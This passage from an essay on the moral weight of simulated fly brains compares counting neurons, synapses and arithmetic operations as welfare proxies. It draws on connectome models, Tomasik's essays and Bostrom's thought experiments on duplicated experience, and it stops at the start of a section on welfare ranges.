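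Eon's fly is better grounded than this, because its wiring comes from a fly and its output neurons have known roles in the behaviors they trigger. But the hybrid shows that realistic walking is not evidence that the connectome produced it. If we counted only the cells that help produce the behaviors in Eon's video, the number would probably be far below 127,400, since Shiu's model used fewer than 500 cells to respond to a strong taste of sugar.

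### The dilemma

None of these systems comes close to doing everything a fly does. If someone trained a network of 2,000 units that did, people who weight by neurons would have two uncomfortable options.

If a network of 2,000 neurons behaves identically to a fly with 140,000, people who assign weight by neuron count could give it the fly's full weight. But then losing 138,000 neurons would not have reduced the weight, so the number of neurons can't have been what mattered. They could instead give the network 2,000/140,000 of the fly's weight, or 1.4%, but then two systems that behave identically would differ 70-fold in weight because one has more neurons.

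Jin and colleagues built something like this pair for walking. They turned the connectome of a fly's brain into a controller for Vaxenburg's simulated fly body, with one unit per neuron, or about 140,000 units. They trained it to imitate Vaxenburg's walking network, which has 2,048 units, and then refined it by trial and error. For comparison, they trained three other networks in the same way and measured how far each simulated fly's orientation strayed from its target.

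| Network | Units | Error walking straight at 3 cm/s | Error in a sharp turn at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | about 140,000 | 5.6° | 8.3° |
| Connectome with shuffled connections | about 140,000 | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random network | about 140,000 | 11.3° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network | 2,048 | 7.2° | 13.9° |

The connectome network did best, which is some evidence that its wiring suits a fly's body. Size alone gave no such advantage. With its connections shuffled, the connectome network did slightly worse than the small network at walking straight and about equally well in sharp turns. The random network, which was also large, lost its direction almost completely when turning. Counting units would still give each of the three large networks 68 times the weight of the small one.

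### A machine that looks everything up

It can be reasonable to give different weights to systems that behave alike. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in a gigantic table of sensible conversations that its programmers wrote in advance. Until the table runs out, the machine's replies are as good as a person's. But it only looks up replies, and Block concluded that a system's intelligence depends on how it produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself. If welfare also depends on internal processing, a lookup table that produced a fly's movements might have no welfare.

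A lookup table that reproduced a fly's behavior would need an entry for every possible history of sensory input. With only ten on-or-off signals, sampled every 15 milliseconds, one second of life would require roughly 10^200 entries. Nobody could build such a table, but Vaxenburg's flight system does contain a small one. It stores a standard wing-beat pattern at slightly different frequencies. At each step the program reads six wing angles from the table, and the trained network corrects them. The stored angles help the simulated fly stay in the air, but it would be odd to give them any moral weight for that.

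Block's machine supports giving a compressed model less weight than a fly if the model lacks the relevant processing, but it doesn't support measuring that processing by the number of parts. The machine's table is far larger than a brain and does almost nothing with its contents. Its entries never change, so they don't count as simulated units. A neuron count would give the table little or no weight, but only because there is nothing to count, and the same count could give a large weight to a big network that does nothing useful.

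Small size may even be evidence of processing. The flight network takes 62 numbers as input. If we rounded each to one of ten levels, a table with an answer for every combination would need 10^62 entries. A network of 768 units can't store that many answers separately, so it must use regularities in how a fly's body moves through the air. This doesn't make the flight network conscious, but we can't assume a compressed model resembles Block's machine just because it is small.

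### Brains that do more with less

Research on small brains supports the other option, giving the compressed fly a full fly's weight. Tomasik quotes a passage from "Are Bigger Brains Better?", in which Chittka and Niven report that abilities such as attention and judging number may need very few neurons. They attribute the size of large brains partly to large bodies, which require larger neurons. Larger brains also contain more copies of the same circuits. Chittka and Niven think these copies add precision and storage but are unlikely to produce the big changes in behavior that people often expect from a larger brain.

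The counts of distinct behaviors that Tomasik quotes also make it hard to treat the number of neurons as a good measure of what an animal can do. Honeybee workers have 59, while North American moose have 22, despite the moose's far larger brain. These counts depend heavily on what an observer treats as one behavior (removing dead bees from the hive is one, and biting an intruder is another), so they are weak evidence about how much an animal can feel.

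In the essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik concludes that small brains deserve more weight per neuron. He compares small brains to startups, where each employee plays a large part in the company's success, and large brains to corporations in which whole departments do the same task. As a rough approximation, he suggests making weight proportional to the number of neurons raised to the power 2/5. He chose this exponent because it makes a human count for about 100 times as much as a cockroach, the largest ratio he finds intuitive.

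With Tomasik's exponent, a fly's weight rises from 1 in 614,000 to about 1 in 207, and the 2,000-unit network gets 18% of a fly's weight instead of 1.4%. This makes the dilemma less severe, but the weights of two systems that do all the same things would still differ more than fivefold. The same problem could arise without computers. If a species of fly evolved to do everything that *Drosophila* does with half as many neurons, any function that increases with neuron count would give that species less weight for being more efficient.

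### What compression leaves out

The best reply for someone who counts neurons is that no existing compressed model does everything a fly can do. These models reproduce the behavior that researchers test but usually lose capacities that nobody tested. For example, Vaxenburg's flight network follows a real fly's path closely, but it changed its wing-beat frequency by at most 10 beats per second during manoeuvres, while real flies changed theirs by up to 40. A four-neuron compass stores a heading as well as a large one does until noise disturbs it. On this view, the number of neurons is a rough guide to everything a brain can do, including things no experimenter has tested.

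This is a good reason to be suspicious of a small network that has passed only a few tests. But the neuron count serves here as evidence about capacities, and that evidence matters less once somebody has tested the capacities directly. A model with 1.4% of a fly's neurons has probably lost something, but we have no particular reason to think the loss is proportional to the number of missing neurons.

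Testing a model in situations that its training didn't cover can partly show how much it has lost. *Sensorimotor delays constrain robust locomotion in a 3D kinematic model* describes a simulated fly that keeps walking through disturbances absent from its training data. It copes less well with them if signals between its body and its controller take longer than they do in a real fly. For assessing welfare, tests that change what the animal needs would be more useful. Vaxenburg's walking network would fail a test of hunger because it has no input for hunger.

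Lesions can reveal differences between a model and an animal that don't show in normal behavior. Biologists silence a type of neuron in a living fly and record what changes, and researchers can run the same test on the units in Cowley's model. Vaxenburg's networks have no units that correspond to cell types, so this test can't be matched there. Researchers could still compare how well a model and an animal withstand damage in general. Removing one neuron from the four-neuron compass would disable two of its four neighboring pairs, which cover half of all headings. In a larger ring, other neurons would still be active at every heading.

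Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with recordings from live animals. Jin and colleagues examined activity in their connectome controller while the simulated fly walked, paused and turned. Neurons of the same broad class tended to respond alike, and the random network showed no comparable grouping. The researchers describe these patterns as consistent with recordings from real flies, though this is a looser test than predicting a particular cell's response.

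The comparison with a random network matters because activity can look meaningful when it isn't. In the worm-fly hybrid, the worm's neurons were rhythmically active as the fly walked, but Brunton and colleagues explain that this was only because the moving legs kept sending them rhythmic signals. A match between a model and a recording is therefore good evidence of functional equivalence only if networks with the wrong wiring fail to produce it.

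## Counting synapses instead of neurons

A neuron count treats all neurons alike, even though some connect to far more cells than others. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* that a typical neuron in the fly's brain receives input from 11 others and sends output to 13, if we ignore weak connections. The CT1 cell in the left hemisphere receives input from 5,080 cells and sends output to 6,399. Counting synapses gives CT1 much more weight than a typical neuron. It also doesn't require deciding how many compartments a cell has, because dividing a simulated cell more finely adds voltages but doesn't change its contacts with other cells.

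### The case for synapses

Shriver notes that some researchers prefer synapse counts because neurons vary so much in their connections, and that more synapses let neurons communicate more. The synapse count may be a better proxy than the neuron count for how much information a brain can process, though Shriver doesn't think any single number is enough.

Synapses also hold much of what distinguishes one brain from another. Two flies have nearly the same types of cell, and Dorkenwald and colleagues report that their strong connections largely match too, but the wiring varies more in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells. This is a good reason to include synapses when copying a particular brain. It's a weaker reason to weight brains by their number of synapses, because the differences between two people usually aren't what makes either person's pain matter.

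Tomasik's essay on the Reducing Suffering website quotes the view that the best weighting available from crude data is "some increasing concave function of synapse count", meaning that weight rises more and more slowly as the count grows. The person quoted suspects that the function levels off below the synapse counts of fish or even insects. If it levels off below those of insects, a fly has nearly as much weight as a person, and counting errors matter little for any simulation with at least as many synapses as a fly.

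Counting synapses is still open to Shriver's objection about the chain of five idle neurons. Each neuron in the chain needs a synapse to pass the signal on, so the chain raises the synapse count without changing what the network does.

### Counting the synapses of a fly

Even in the living animal, the number depends on what one accepts as a synapse. Dorkenwald and colleagues' figures for a single fly brain differ by a factor of almost 50:

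| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| All synapses that software detected in the images | about 130 million |
| Synapses between the 139,255 reconstructed neurons | 54.5 million |
| Connected pairs of neurons with at least five synapses | 2.7 million |

Most of the gap between the first two rows comes from unfinished tracing. A synapse is counted in the second row only if the researchers could trace both of its sides to a reconstructed neuron. They managed this for 94% of the sending sides but only 45% of the receiving sides, many of which lie on tiny twigs. Raising the receiving share from 45% to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 further fragments by hand.

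The last row counts connected pairs, so a pair with 2,400 synapses counts the same as a pair with five. It leaves out every pair with fewer than five, partly because the software sometimes detects synapses that aren't there. With this threshold, about 5,000 of the neurons have no connections. Researchers working on the fly's optic lobes found a threshold of two more suitable, so a pair with three synapses can count as connected in one part of the brain and not in another. These thresholds are sensible for avoiding errors in a map, but they can also exclude real connections.

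Researchers also have to choose what counts as one synapse. In flies, one release site usually faces several receiving cells, and Dorkenwald and colleagues count each of these as a separate synapse. They leave out electrical synapses because the images aren't sharp enough to show them.

Different methods of estimating synapses can therefore give very different totals for similar numbers of neurons. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes a model with 20,089 neurons and about 1 million synapses, which its builders predicted from images of individual neurons. *Physical networks as network-of-networks* uses an electron microscope map of part of the fly's brain, with 21,662 neurons and 13.6 million synapses. The two get almost the same weight if we count neurons, but the second gets about 13 times as much if we count synapses.

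Synapses also differ in strength. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite evidence that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the conductance of an excitatory one, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy captures little of the molecular detail that determines strength. Tomasik adds that a neuron with one extremely strong input and two barely noticeable ones effectively has one input rather than three. Adjusting for strength would require measurements that nobody has for a whole fly.

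### The fly compared with a human

The human figure is much less certain than the fly's. Tomasik's essay quotes an average of 7,000 synaptic connections per neuron, which gives about 600 trillion for 86 billion neurons. A fly, with 54.5 million synapses, would then have 1/11,000,000 of a human's weight, about an eighteenth of the 1/614,000 it has when we count neurons.

The table shows how much the answer changes under other assumptions. The middle row applies the average only to the roughly 20 billion neurons of the cortex and counts no synapses in the rest of the brain, so its total is certainly too low. The last row uses 10,000 synapses per neuron, which some real neurons reach.

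| Human synapses | Fly's weight with 54.5 million | Fly's weight with 130 million |
|---|---|---|
| 600 trillion | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 4.6 million |
| 140 trillion | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 860 trillion | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 6.6 million |

The fly's weight varies by a factor of about six depending on the estimate of total human synapses, and by another factor of 2.4 depending on the estimate for the fly. In every case, counting synapses gives the fly less weight than counting neurons does. The two methods would agree only if the average human neuron had about as many synapses as the average fly neuron, which has 390 using the smaller estimate for the fly.

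A concave function makes the uncertainty matter less. With a square root, the range from 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 16 million shrinks to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4,000.

A more serious problem is that the 7,000 might count connected cells rather than contacts. The fly's figure should then count connected pairs too. Using its 2.7 million strongly connected pairs lowers the fly's weight to 1 in 220 million, although part of that drop occurs because only the fly's count leaves out weak connections.

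The choice between neurons and synapses also matters within a single species. *The connectome of an insect brain* reports 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses for a fly larva. An adult fly is therefore equivalent to 46 larvae if we count neurons, or 99 if we count synapses.

### Twenty contacts and one number

Suppose an excitatory cell A makes 20 synapses onto cell B. Shiu and colleagues give the pair a single weight of 20 in their model. When A fires, the program multiplies this weight by 0.275 mV and raises B's input by 5.5 mV.

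Another programmer could replace Shiu's one stored connection with 20 separate ones, each with a weight of 1. B's input would still rise by 5.5 mV, and every cell in the model would fire at the same times, apart from rounding errors. Merging several synapses into one connection, as Shiu's model does, is also why Minnick and colleagues report only about a third as many connections as synapses.

Adding up the weights gives both programs the same total of 20, but it doesn't reliably count synapses, because a weight measures strength and a single contact 20 times as strong would have the same weight. The scale is also arbitrary. If Shiu and colleagues had doubled every weight and halved the 0.275 mV, the total would have doubled while the simulation behaved the same.

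It's also doubtful that the merged connection should count as 20. In a living brain, learning can strengthen some of the 20 contacts and not others, and in a cell like CT1 they can act on separate parts of the cell. In a point neuron that doesn't learn, they always act together, so the model uses them as one connection even though all 20 represent something real about the fly.

### Shared, generated and missing connections

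A program can also use one number for many connections. In Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, about 1.5 million connections share 604 strengths. In Montbrió and colleagues' network, all connections have the same strength, J. Each of the 10,000 cells connects to every other, which makes about 100 million connections, nearly twice the 54.5 million in the fly's brain. The program can average the activity of all the cells, multiply by J and give every cell the result, instead of processing each connection separately.

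Some programs may not store their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of moving data now limit mammal-sized simulations more than processing power does. At one byte each, a quadrillion connections (roughly the number in Izhikevich's simulation) would fill 1,000 terabytes. A programmer can avoid storing them by using a random-number generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number. For example, whenever cell 5 fires, the program starts the generator at 5, gets the same list of target cells as before, delivers the signals and discards the list.

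The simulated cells respond just as they would if the list were kept in memory, so it would be odd to say that the network has no synapses. But if synapses matter because they hold information specific to one brain, a short rule and some starting numbers hold very little of it. The rule also can't record learning, so the program has to store any changes that experience makes to the connections.

Missing connections can inflate a count of stored weights. The fly's 139,255 neurons form about 19.4 billion ordered pairs, but only 2.7 million of those pairs have five or more synapses. A program can store just those 2.7 million weights or a full table with a number for every pair, almost all of them zero. Both give the same simulation, but the table has about 7,200 times as many entries.

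Leaving zeros out of the count works if the weights never change. In a network that learns, however, a zero in the table may later become a working connection, whereas a pair missing from the shorter list can't. It seemed reasonable to count silent neurons that could respond under other conditions, but applying the same rule to the table would give a fly 19.4 billion synapses before it had learned anything. Leaving out only zeros would also still count the many tiny weights that training tends to leave, even though deleting them might have no noticeable effect.

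Tomasik's essay mentions a proposal that comes close to counting every possible pair of neurons. Metcalfe's law holds that the value of a telephone network is proportional to the square of its number of users, and by analogy, the value of a brain may depend on the square of its number of neurons. A fly would then have about 1/380,000,000,000 of a human's weight. Tomasik replies that real neurons connect to only a small share of the others, and that if every neuron connected to every other equally strongly, the connections would carry no information. Montbrió's network connects every neuron to every other with equal strength.

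### Why parameters are not synapses

Like synapses, the parameters of a trained network affect how strongly one unit influences another, but some aren't connections and shouldn't be counted as synapses. Of the 734 parameters in Lappalainen's model, 130 are resting voltages and time constants.

Parameters can also describe what happens inside a single cell. If each parameter counted as a synapse, Beniaguev and colleagues' imitation of one pyramidal neuron would have almost a fifth as many synapses as a fly's whole brain. However, many of its parameters describe a type of cell rather than differences between individual brains.

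Even parameters that do connect units are not always independent. If 1,000 units each connect to another 1,000, the connections have a million weights. When those weights are regular enough, a programmer can replace them with two tables of 10,000 numbers each, which multiply to give exactly the same weights. The second group of units then receives the same input as before, from a fiftieth as many parameters.

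Vaxenburg and colleagues' walking network has four layers of 512 units, or 1.5% as many units as the fly has neurons. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the layers have 786,432 connections between them. That is 1.4% of the fly's 54.5 million contacts but 29% of its 2.7 million strong connections. A weight is more like a connected pair of neurons than a contact, because two units share at most one weight, while two neurons can share many contacts. However, none of the weights corresponds to a particular pair of neurons in a fly.

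### What a synapse count corrects

Counting synapses helps with some of the point-neuron simulations. If a human brain has 600 trillion synapses, Lu and colleagues' model, which has 47.8 trillion, gets about 8% of a person's weight instead of the full weight it gets when neurons are counted. This seems like an improvement, given how sparsely its cells are connected.

Counting synapses doesn't capture differences in the pattern of connections. Shiu and colleagues' shuffled networks have the same synapse count as the original, but they almost never respond to sugar as a fly does.

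The correction for Lu's model is also easy to undo by replacing each connection with 13 parallel ones, each a thirteenth as strong. If the simulated cells only add up their synaptic inputs, they would fire exactly as before, but the model would have about 620 trillion synapses and be given slightly more weight than a person.

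## Counting computation instead of neurons

If neurons and synapses matter only as signs of how much information a brain can process, it may be better to count the processing itself, which we can measure directly in a program.

The usual unit of computation is the arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A simulation's operation count is the number of operations it takes to simulate one second of the animal's life. This count doesn't depend on the computer's speed. Izhikevich's program took 50 days to simulate one second, and a faster machine might take a minute, but both would do the same arithmetic.

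To put a living fly or human into the formula, we have to use the operation count of a program that simulates its brain, because the brain itself doesn't run arithmetic operations as a program does. That count depends heavily on which program we choose.

### Estimates for a human brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated how much computing power it would take to run a human brain in real time at various levels of detail:

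| Level of detail | What the program updates | Steps per second | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population averages | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Compartments with ion channels | 10^16 variables | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Metabolic chemicals | 10^18 variables | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 variables | 1 million | 10^30 |
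| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Sandberg and Bostrom describe these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". At 10 operations per connection, the figures for spiking neurons actually multiply to 10^19. Elsewhere, the roadmap gives 1.2 × 10^18 for a brain whose neurons have 10,000 detailed compartments each, but this seems to use the number of operations per millisecond as the number per second. Correcting this raises the estimate to 1.2 × 10^21.

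These errors are small compared with the disagreement about how much detail a simulation needs. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in the roadmap's workshop thought the most plausible levels of detail were those requiring 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second. The highest of these figures is 10 million times the lowest. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called the requirements "radically uncertain". They made new estimates for point neurons and for neurons with five compartments. In both cases, a single modern graphics processor could simulate a fly's brain, while a mouse's would probably need a small cluster of them and a human's a very large one. For a mouse, the estimates range from 0.3 million to 4 million operations per neuron per second.

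More operations don't always produce a more lifelike neuron. The roadmap includes Izhikevich's comparison of how many features of real neurons' firing various models can reproduce, and how many operations each model needs per millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the currents through a cell's ion channels, reproduces 19 features with 1,200 operations. Izhikevich's own model leaves out the channels and reproduces 21 features with 13 operations. Counting operations would give a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron about 92 times as much weight as an Izhikevich neuron.

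### One fly, several programs

Suppose a program simulates a fly's brain with 140,000 point neurons. It updates every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and each update takes about 10 operations. The updates then take about 14 billion operations per simulated second (140,000 × 10,000 × 10).

Halving the time step doubles the number of updates, so the count rises to 28 billion. The spikes may move by a fraction of a tenth of a millisecond, but the fly does nothing new. The same problem arises with numerical compartments, where the modeller divides space more finely instead of time.

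The program also has to deliver signals between neurons. A simple way to do this is to store the full table of possible connections and multiply it by the list of current spikes at every step. Each of the 140,000 × 140,000 entries needs one multiplication and one addition, so 10,000 steps take about 390 trillion operations, some 28,000 times as many as the cell updates. Almost all of the multiplications involve a zero. A programmer might still use this method, because GPUs are very good at multiplying large tables, and at two bytes per entry this one would fit in the memory of a large modern GPU.

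An event-driven program does far less computation because it updates a neuron only when a signal arrives. It can do this because a simple point neuron's voltage follows a known curve between signals. In Shiu and colleagues' model, a strong taste of sugar activates 455 neurons. Suppose each of them fires 50 times per second and sends every spike to 19 others, about the average number of strong connections per neuron in a fly's brain. The program would then deliver roughly 430,000 signals per simulated second. If each delivery takes 30 operations, the total is about 13 million operations per simulated second.

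The next table compares these programs, using the roadmap's 10^18 operations for a human.

| Program | Operations per simulated second | Weight (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Event-driven | 13 million | 1 in 77 billion |
| Cell updates every 0.1 ms | 14 billion | 1 in 71 million |
| Cell updates every 0.05 ms | 28 billion | 1 in 36 million |
| Full table of connections every 0.1 ms | 390 trillion | 1 in 2,600 |

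All four programs simulate essentially the same activity in the same 140,000 neurons, but the last gets 30 million times as much weight as the first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate roughly 100 trillion operations for a mouse's brain, which would give the last program about four times as much weight as a mouse.

We also have to decide which operations count as part of the fly. The roadmap estimates that a virtual world convincing enough for a human would take several hundred trillion operations per second. If we put the simulated fly in such a world, the program would use over 10,000 times as many operations to simulate the world as to update the fly's neurons.

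For living animals, if we simulate the fly and the human in the same way, counting operations mostly gives the same answer as counting either neurons or synapses. If both programs use 10 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, these choices cancel and the fly's weight is 1 in 614,000, the same as when we count neurons. If both programs also update every synapse at every step, most of the operations are synapse updates, and the fly's weight is close to the 1 in 11 million we get by counting synapses.

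Even then, the choices don't always cancel. The roadmap assumes that a human neuron fires about once per second and has 10,000 synapses, which means 10,000 deliveries per neuron per second. A program with a time step of 0.1 milliseconds would also update each neuron 10,000 times per second, so an event-driven program saves little computation. Switching both brains to event-driven programs would therefore reduce the fly's count about a thousandfold and leave the human's roughly the same. Zanichelli and colleagues expect savings of several orders of magnitude for humans too, apparently because the time-stepped programs they consider update every synapse at every step.

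### Physical and algorithmic size

Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay on brain size distinguishes a mind's physical size from its algorithmic size. He imagines two computers that perform the same operations, one made of Lego and the other of individual atoms. A robot would behave identically if connected to either one, and Tomasik thinks the two minds should count about equally. Someone could rearrange the Lego into millions of tiny computers, but he doesn't think that potential gives the Lego computer extra value now.

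Counting operations fits this view well, since the Lego and the atoms perform the same number. But Tomasik doesn't think algorithmic size is enough to decide how much a brain should count either. Two brains might differ only in that one uses much less efficient algorithms, and it seems wrong for that brain to count more in proportion to its extra steps. He mentions two methods of sorting a list, bubble sort and quicksort. Both produce the same sorted list, but for 1,000 items a basic bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while quicksort makes about 11,000 on average.

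In another essay, *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. You couldn't tell whether your brain ran on thick wires or thin ones, or whether it used one neuron or many to carry the same signal, so by this principle such waste seems irrelevant.

In 2016 he added that the principle is slightly inadequate, partly because it's unclear what "telling" means. A person who can't speak or move may be unable to report any difference, and a fly certainly can't. This problem matters less for the fly programs above, because the program that multiplies by zeros and the one that skips them produce the same voltages in every simulated neuron, apart from rounding. No process inside the fly could respond to the difference, whatever "telling" means.

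### Splitting one computer into two

Some extra operations do seem to add welfare, though. If two computers each simulate a suffering fly, they perform twice as many operations as one would, and there is plausibly twice as much suffering. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) examines when a second run of the same computation produces a second experience.

Bostrom first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, a view he calls Duplication. On the opposite view, Unification, they share one. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. It would also mean that nobody could ever cause any pain in an infinite universe, where every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. The only explicit opinion he could find in print was Arnold Zuboff's, which favored Unification.

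Bostrom then imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind together with its virtual surroundings. He turns it into two computers by doing the following to every part:

1. A signal travels along a wire as usual.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart.

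There is one experience at the start and, if Duplication is true, two at the end. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and the last step only moves apart two things that already work separately. Bostrom concludes that the second experience appears when the insulation goes in.

No current was crossing the plane, so the insulation changes only what would happen in other circumstances, not what happens in the wire. Before, if something had blocked the upper half, the current would have flowed around it through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own input regardless of the other. Bostrom thinks this ability to respond independently is crucial to whether there are two minds or one.

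Bostrom next considers doubling each logic gate, the basic component that performs one simple step. Two identical gates sit side by side, and their outputs merge before they reach the next pair, so the two copies can never differ for longer than a single step. Bostrom thinks this produces no second experience, because a single gate is far too simple to have one. If the copies stay separate for longer stretches, one stretch will eventually contain enough gates, for long enough, to produce an experience by itself, and that part of the experience then exists twice. Tomasik suggests that insulating some of the gates might give something like 1.5 minds, but on Bostrom's account certain parts of the experience exist in two full copies and the rest in one.

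This is a serious problem for the operation count. Halving the time step, doubling every gate, or running a second fly on another computer would each raise the simulated fly's count from 14 billion to 28 billion. If Bostrom is right, only the last of these adds a fly.

### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom also considers unreliable insulation, which lets signals cross with some probability at each moment. There is one computer if signals always cross and two if they never do. For probabilities in between, we can't say that some parts of the experience exist twice and others once, because the insulation is equally leaky everywhere. It would also be arbitrary to pick an exact probability at which a whole second experience appears.

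A similar case involves one computer whose gates each follow their rule 99% of the time but, by luck, make no mistakes during the run. If the gates were perfectly reliable, the computer would clearly be running the program, whereas if their outputs were completely random, it would only be imitating the program by chance. Bostrom thinks a sharp boundary between these two cases is implausible, so he proposes that the quantity of experience falls gradually as the gates become less reliable, and that a computer might produce, for example, 0.85 of an experience.

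The experience would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a certain pain than when two people have identical ones. Bostrom allows that one could instead say it is indeterminate whether the program is running, but he thinks fractions would then be a useful way to make the idea of a mind more precise.

The lucky run will never happen in practice, because even with only a million gate operations, the chance that all of them go right is about 1 in 10^4365. The case of the leaky insulation doesn't depend on luck, because both halves carry the same signals whether or not anything crosses between them.

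These fractions describe how many copies of an experience there are, and we still need to know how much each copy counts. If a computer produced 0.85 of a fly's experience, it would get 0.85 of a fly's weight, whether that weight is 1 in 614,000 or something else.

The idea weakens Chalmers's argument that consciousness can't fade unnoticed as devices replace a person's neurons. Bostrom replies that the *quantity* of experience could fall while its quality stayed the same, so the person would notice nothing. He doesn't claim that this would happen, and he thinks Chalmers's conclusion may be right for other reasons. But if it did happen, a replacement neuron could count for less than the original even though the animal's behavior and the quality of its experience never changed.

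### Whether redundancy adds value

Some people think thicker wires do matter. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering describes a similar thought experiment by Paul Almond, who concludes that "the greater the degree of redundancy in the substrate, the greater the value" of a mind, other things being equal.

There is a reasonable argument for this view. Sliding in the insulation seems too minor a change to double the amount of experience, since every electron moves as it did before. If the two halves together have no more experience than the original, each must have half as much. A computer with wires twice as thick would then have twice as much experience even before the insulation is added.

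Bostrom answers that the insulation removes a dependence between the halves, which is a real change even though it doesn't show up in any current. Tomasik says he may agree with Bostrom that the size of the wires is irrelevant, or nearly so. Almond's view also has the odd practical consequence that the same simulated fly would lose value every time somebody moved it to a newer chip with smaller components.

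Even if Almond is right, his view gives little support to counting operations, because making a wire thicker adds redundancy but no operations. Multiplying by zero does add operations, but the zeros couldn't take over if another part failed, so they add no redundancy. Of the wasteful fly programs, only the one with doubled gates would clearly deserve extra weight.

### Many flies on one chip

Modern GPU clusters can also interweave the calculations for many chatbot responses, as Shiller (2025) discusses in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*. If one of these computations would be conscious when run alone, it's unclear how many minds the cluster contains when it interweaves them. Shiller describes two coherent positions, that a cluster can contain many minds or that it can contain at most one, and sees no clear way to decide between them.

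A programmer could likewise simulate 1,000 flies with the same wiring by storing one set of connections and applying it to 1,000 lists of spikes. The program would perform about 1,000 times as many operations as it would for one fly. If we expose each fly to a different smell, each responds to its own, so Bostrom's test seems to favor 1,000 minds. On the position that allows at most one mind, the same number of operations may produce one mind or none. To turn operations into welfare, we would first have to know how many minds there are, and we can't work that out from the number of operations.

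### Counting only the operations the task needs

The natural fix is to count only the operations that the task needs. We would give every program that simulates the same fly the operation count of the one that uses the fewest. The multiplications by zero, the doubled gates and the unnecessarily small time steps would then not add to the count.

We may never know which program needs the least computation. Mathematicians don't know the smallest number of operations required even to multiply two large tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two tables with two rows and two columns can be multiplied using seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, and researchers have since found many ways to multiply larger tables with fewer operations. If we used the most efficient known program instead, a fly's weight would fall whenever somebody published a better algorithm, presumably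 even if the fly were alive rather than simulated. The first event-driven simulation would have cut that weight a thousandfold.

The repair also gives the wrong result for copies, at least if we accept Duplication. Simulating two identical flies in identical surroundings takes the fewest operations if we simulate one and report the result twice. So if we count only the necessary operations, the second fly adds almost nothing, even if it runs on a separate computer. We could apply the repair to each fly separately, but this again requires knowing how many flies there are.

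"The task" could also mean several things. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation, published a report on the brain's computing power that distinguishes two of these meanings. One method estimates the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. Another takes a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, and scales up the computation those systems use to the whole brain. The roadmap lists an estimate of the second kind by Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with image-processing programs and arrived at about 10^14 operations per second for the whole brain, a ten-thousandth of the roadmap's own figure for spiking neurons.

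If the task is only to produce the fly's behavior, the program that needs the least computation is probably a compressed model, perhaps one with no neurons. Noorman and colleagues needed at least three or four model neurons to store a fly's heading, but an ordinary program can store it as one number and add each turn to it. Giving a living fly only the weight of such a program raises the dilemma about compressed models again, because any processing the fly's brain does beyond the minimum would add nothing to the fly's weight.

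Compressed models don't always need less computation, however. Vaxenburg and colleagues' walking network runs 500 times per second. If its layers are fully connected, each run takes about 1.6 million operations, so the network performs about 790 million per second. That is far fewer than the 14 billion for the time-stepped brain, but about 60 times as many as the 13 million for the event-driven one.

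A program can do even less arithmetic than a compressed model, because it can replace almost any calculation by looking up the answer in a table prepared in advance. Block's machine is the extreme case and does hardly any arithmetic. It seems right to give that machine little weight, but the repair would give a living fly the same small weight, because the machine would do the least arithmetic of any program that behaves like the fly. We could exclude the machine by limiting how much memory a program may use, but the limit would then partly determine the fly's weight, and it's hard to see how to choose one.

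We could instead define the task as reproducing what each neuron does, as well as the behavior. This rules out the lookup table and the compressed models, and it keeps the fly's weight from shrinking to the computation needed for a few simple rules. But it assumes that the neuron is the right level of detail, an assumption that counting operations was supposed to let us avoid. If every neuron also needs about the same number of operations, the fly's weight is once again 1 in 614,000.

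## Which count carries over from animals to simulations

Even if neuron counts track something about welfare across animals, they need to track it in programs too before anyone can use them to weight a simulation. They could fail there in the same ways that tree rings can fail as a proxy for a tree's age. Rings work well where winters are cold, because trees there usually grow one a year, but they work poorly in parts of the tropics with no clear seasons, and carving extra rings into a trunk doesn't make the tree any older.

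### Why proxies work across species

In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) examine whether we can compare the welfare of beings with different substrates, such as a human made of cells and a mind running on silicon. They describe each being as having a welfare range, from the worst state it can be in to the best. In their example, an elephant's range is −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's is −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant 10% as badly off as it can be is at −0.09, while an ant 50% as badly off as it can be is at −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off. Neuron counts are one way to set the width of these ranges. With this weighting, if a human's range is −1 to 1, a fly's is about −0.0000016 to 0.0000016.

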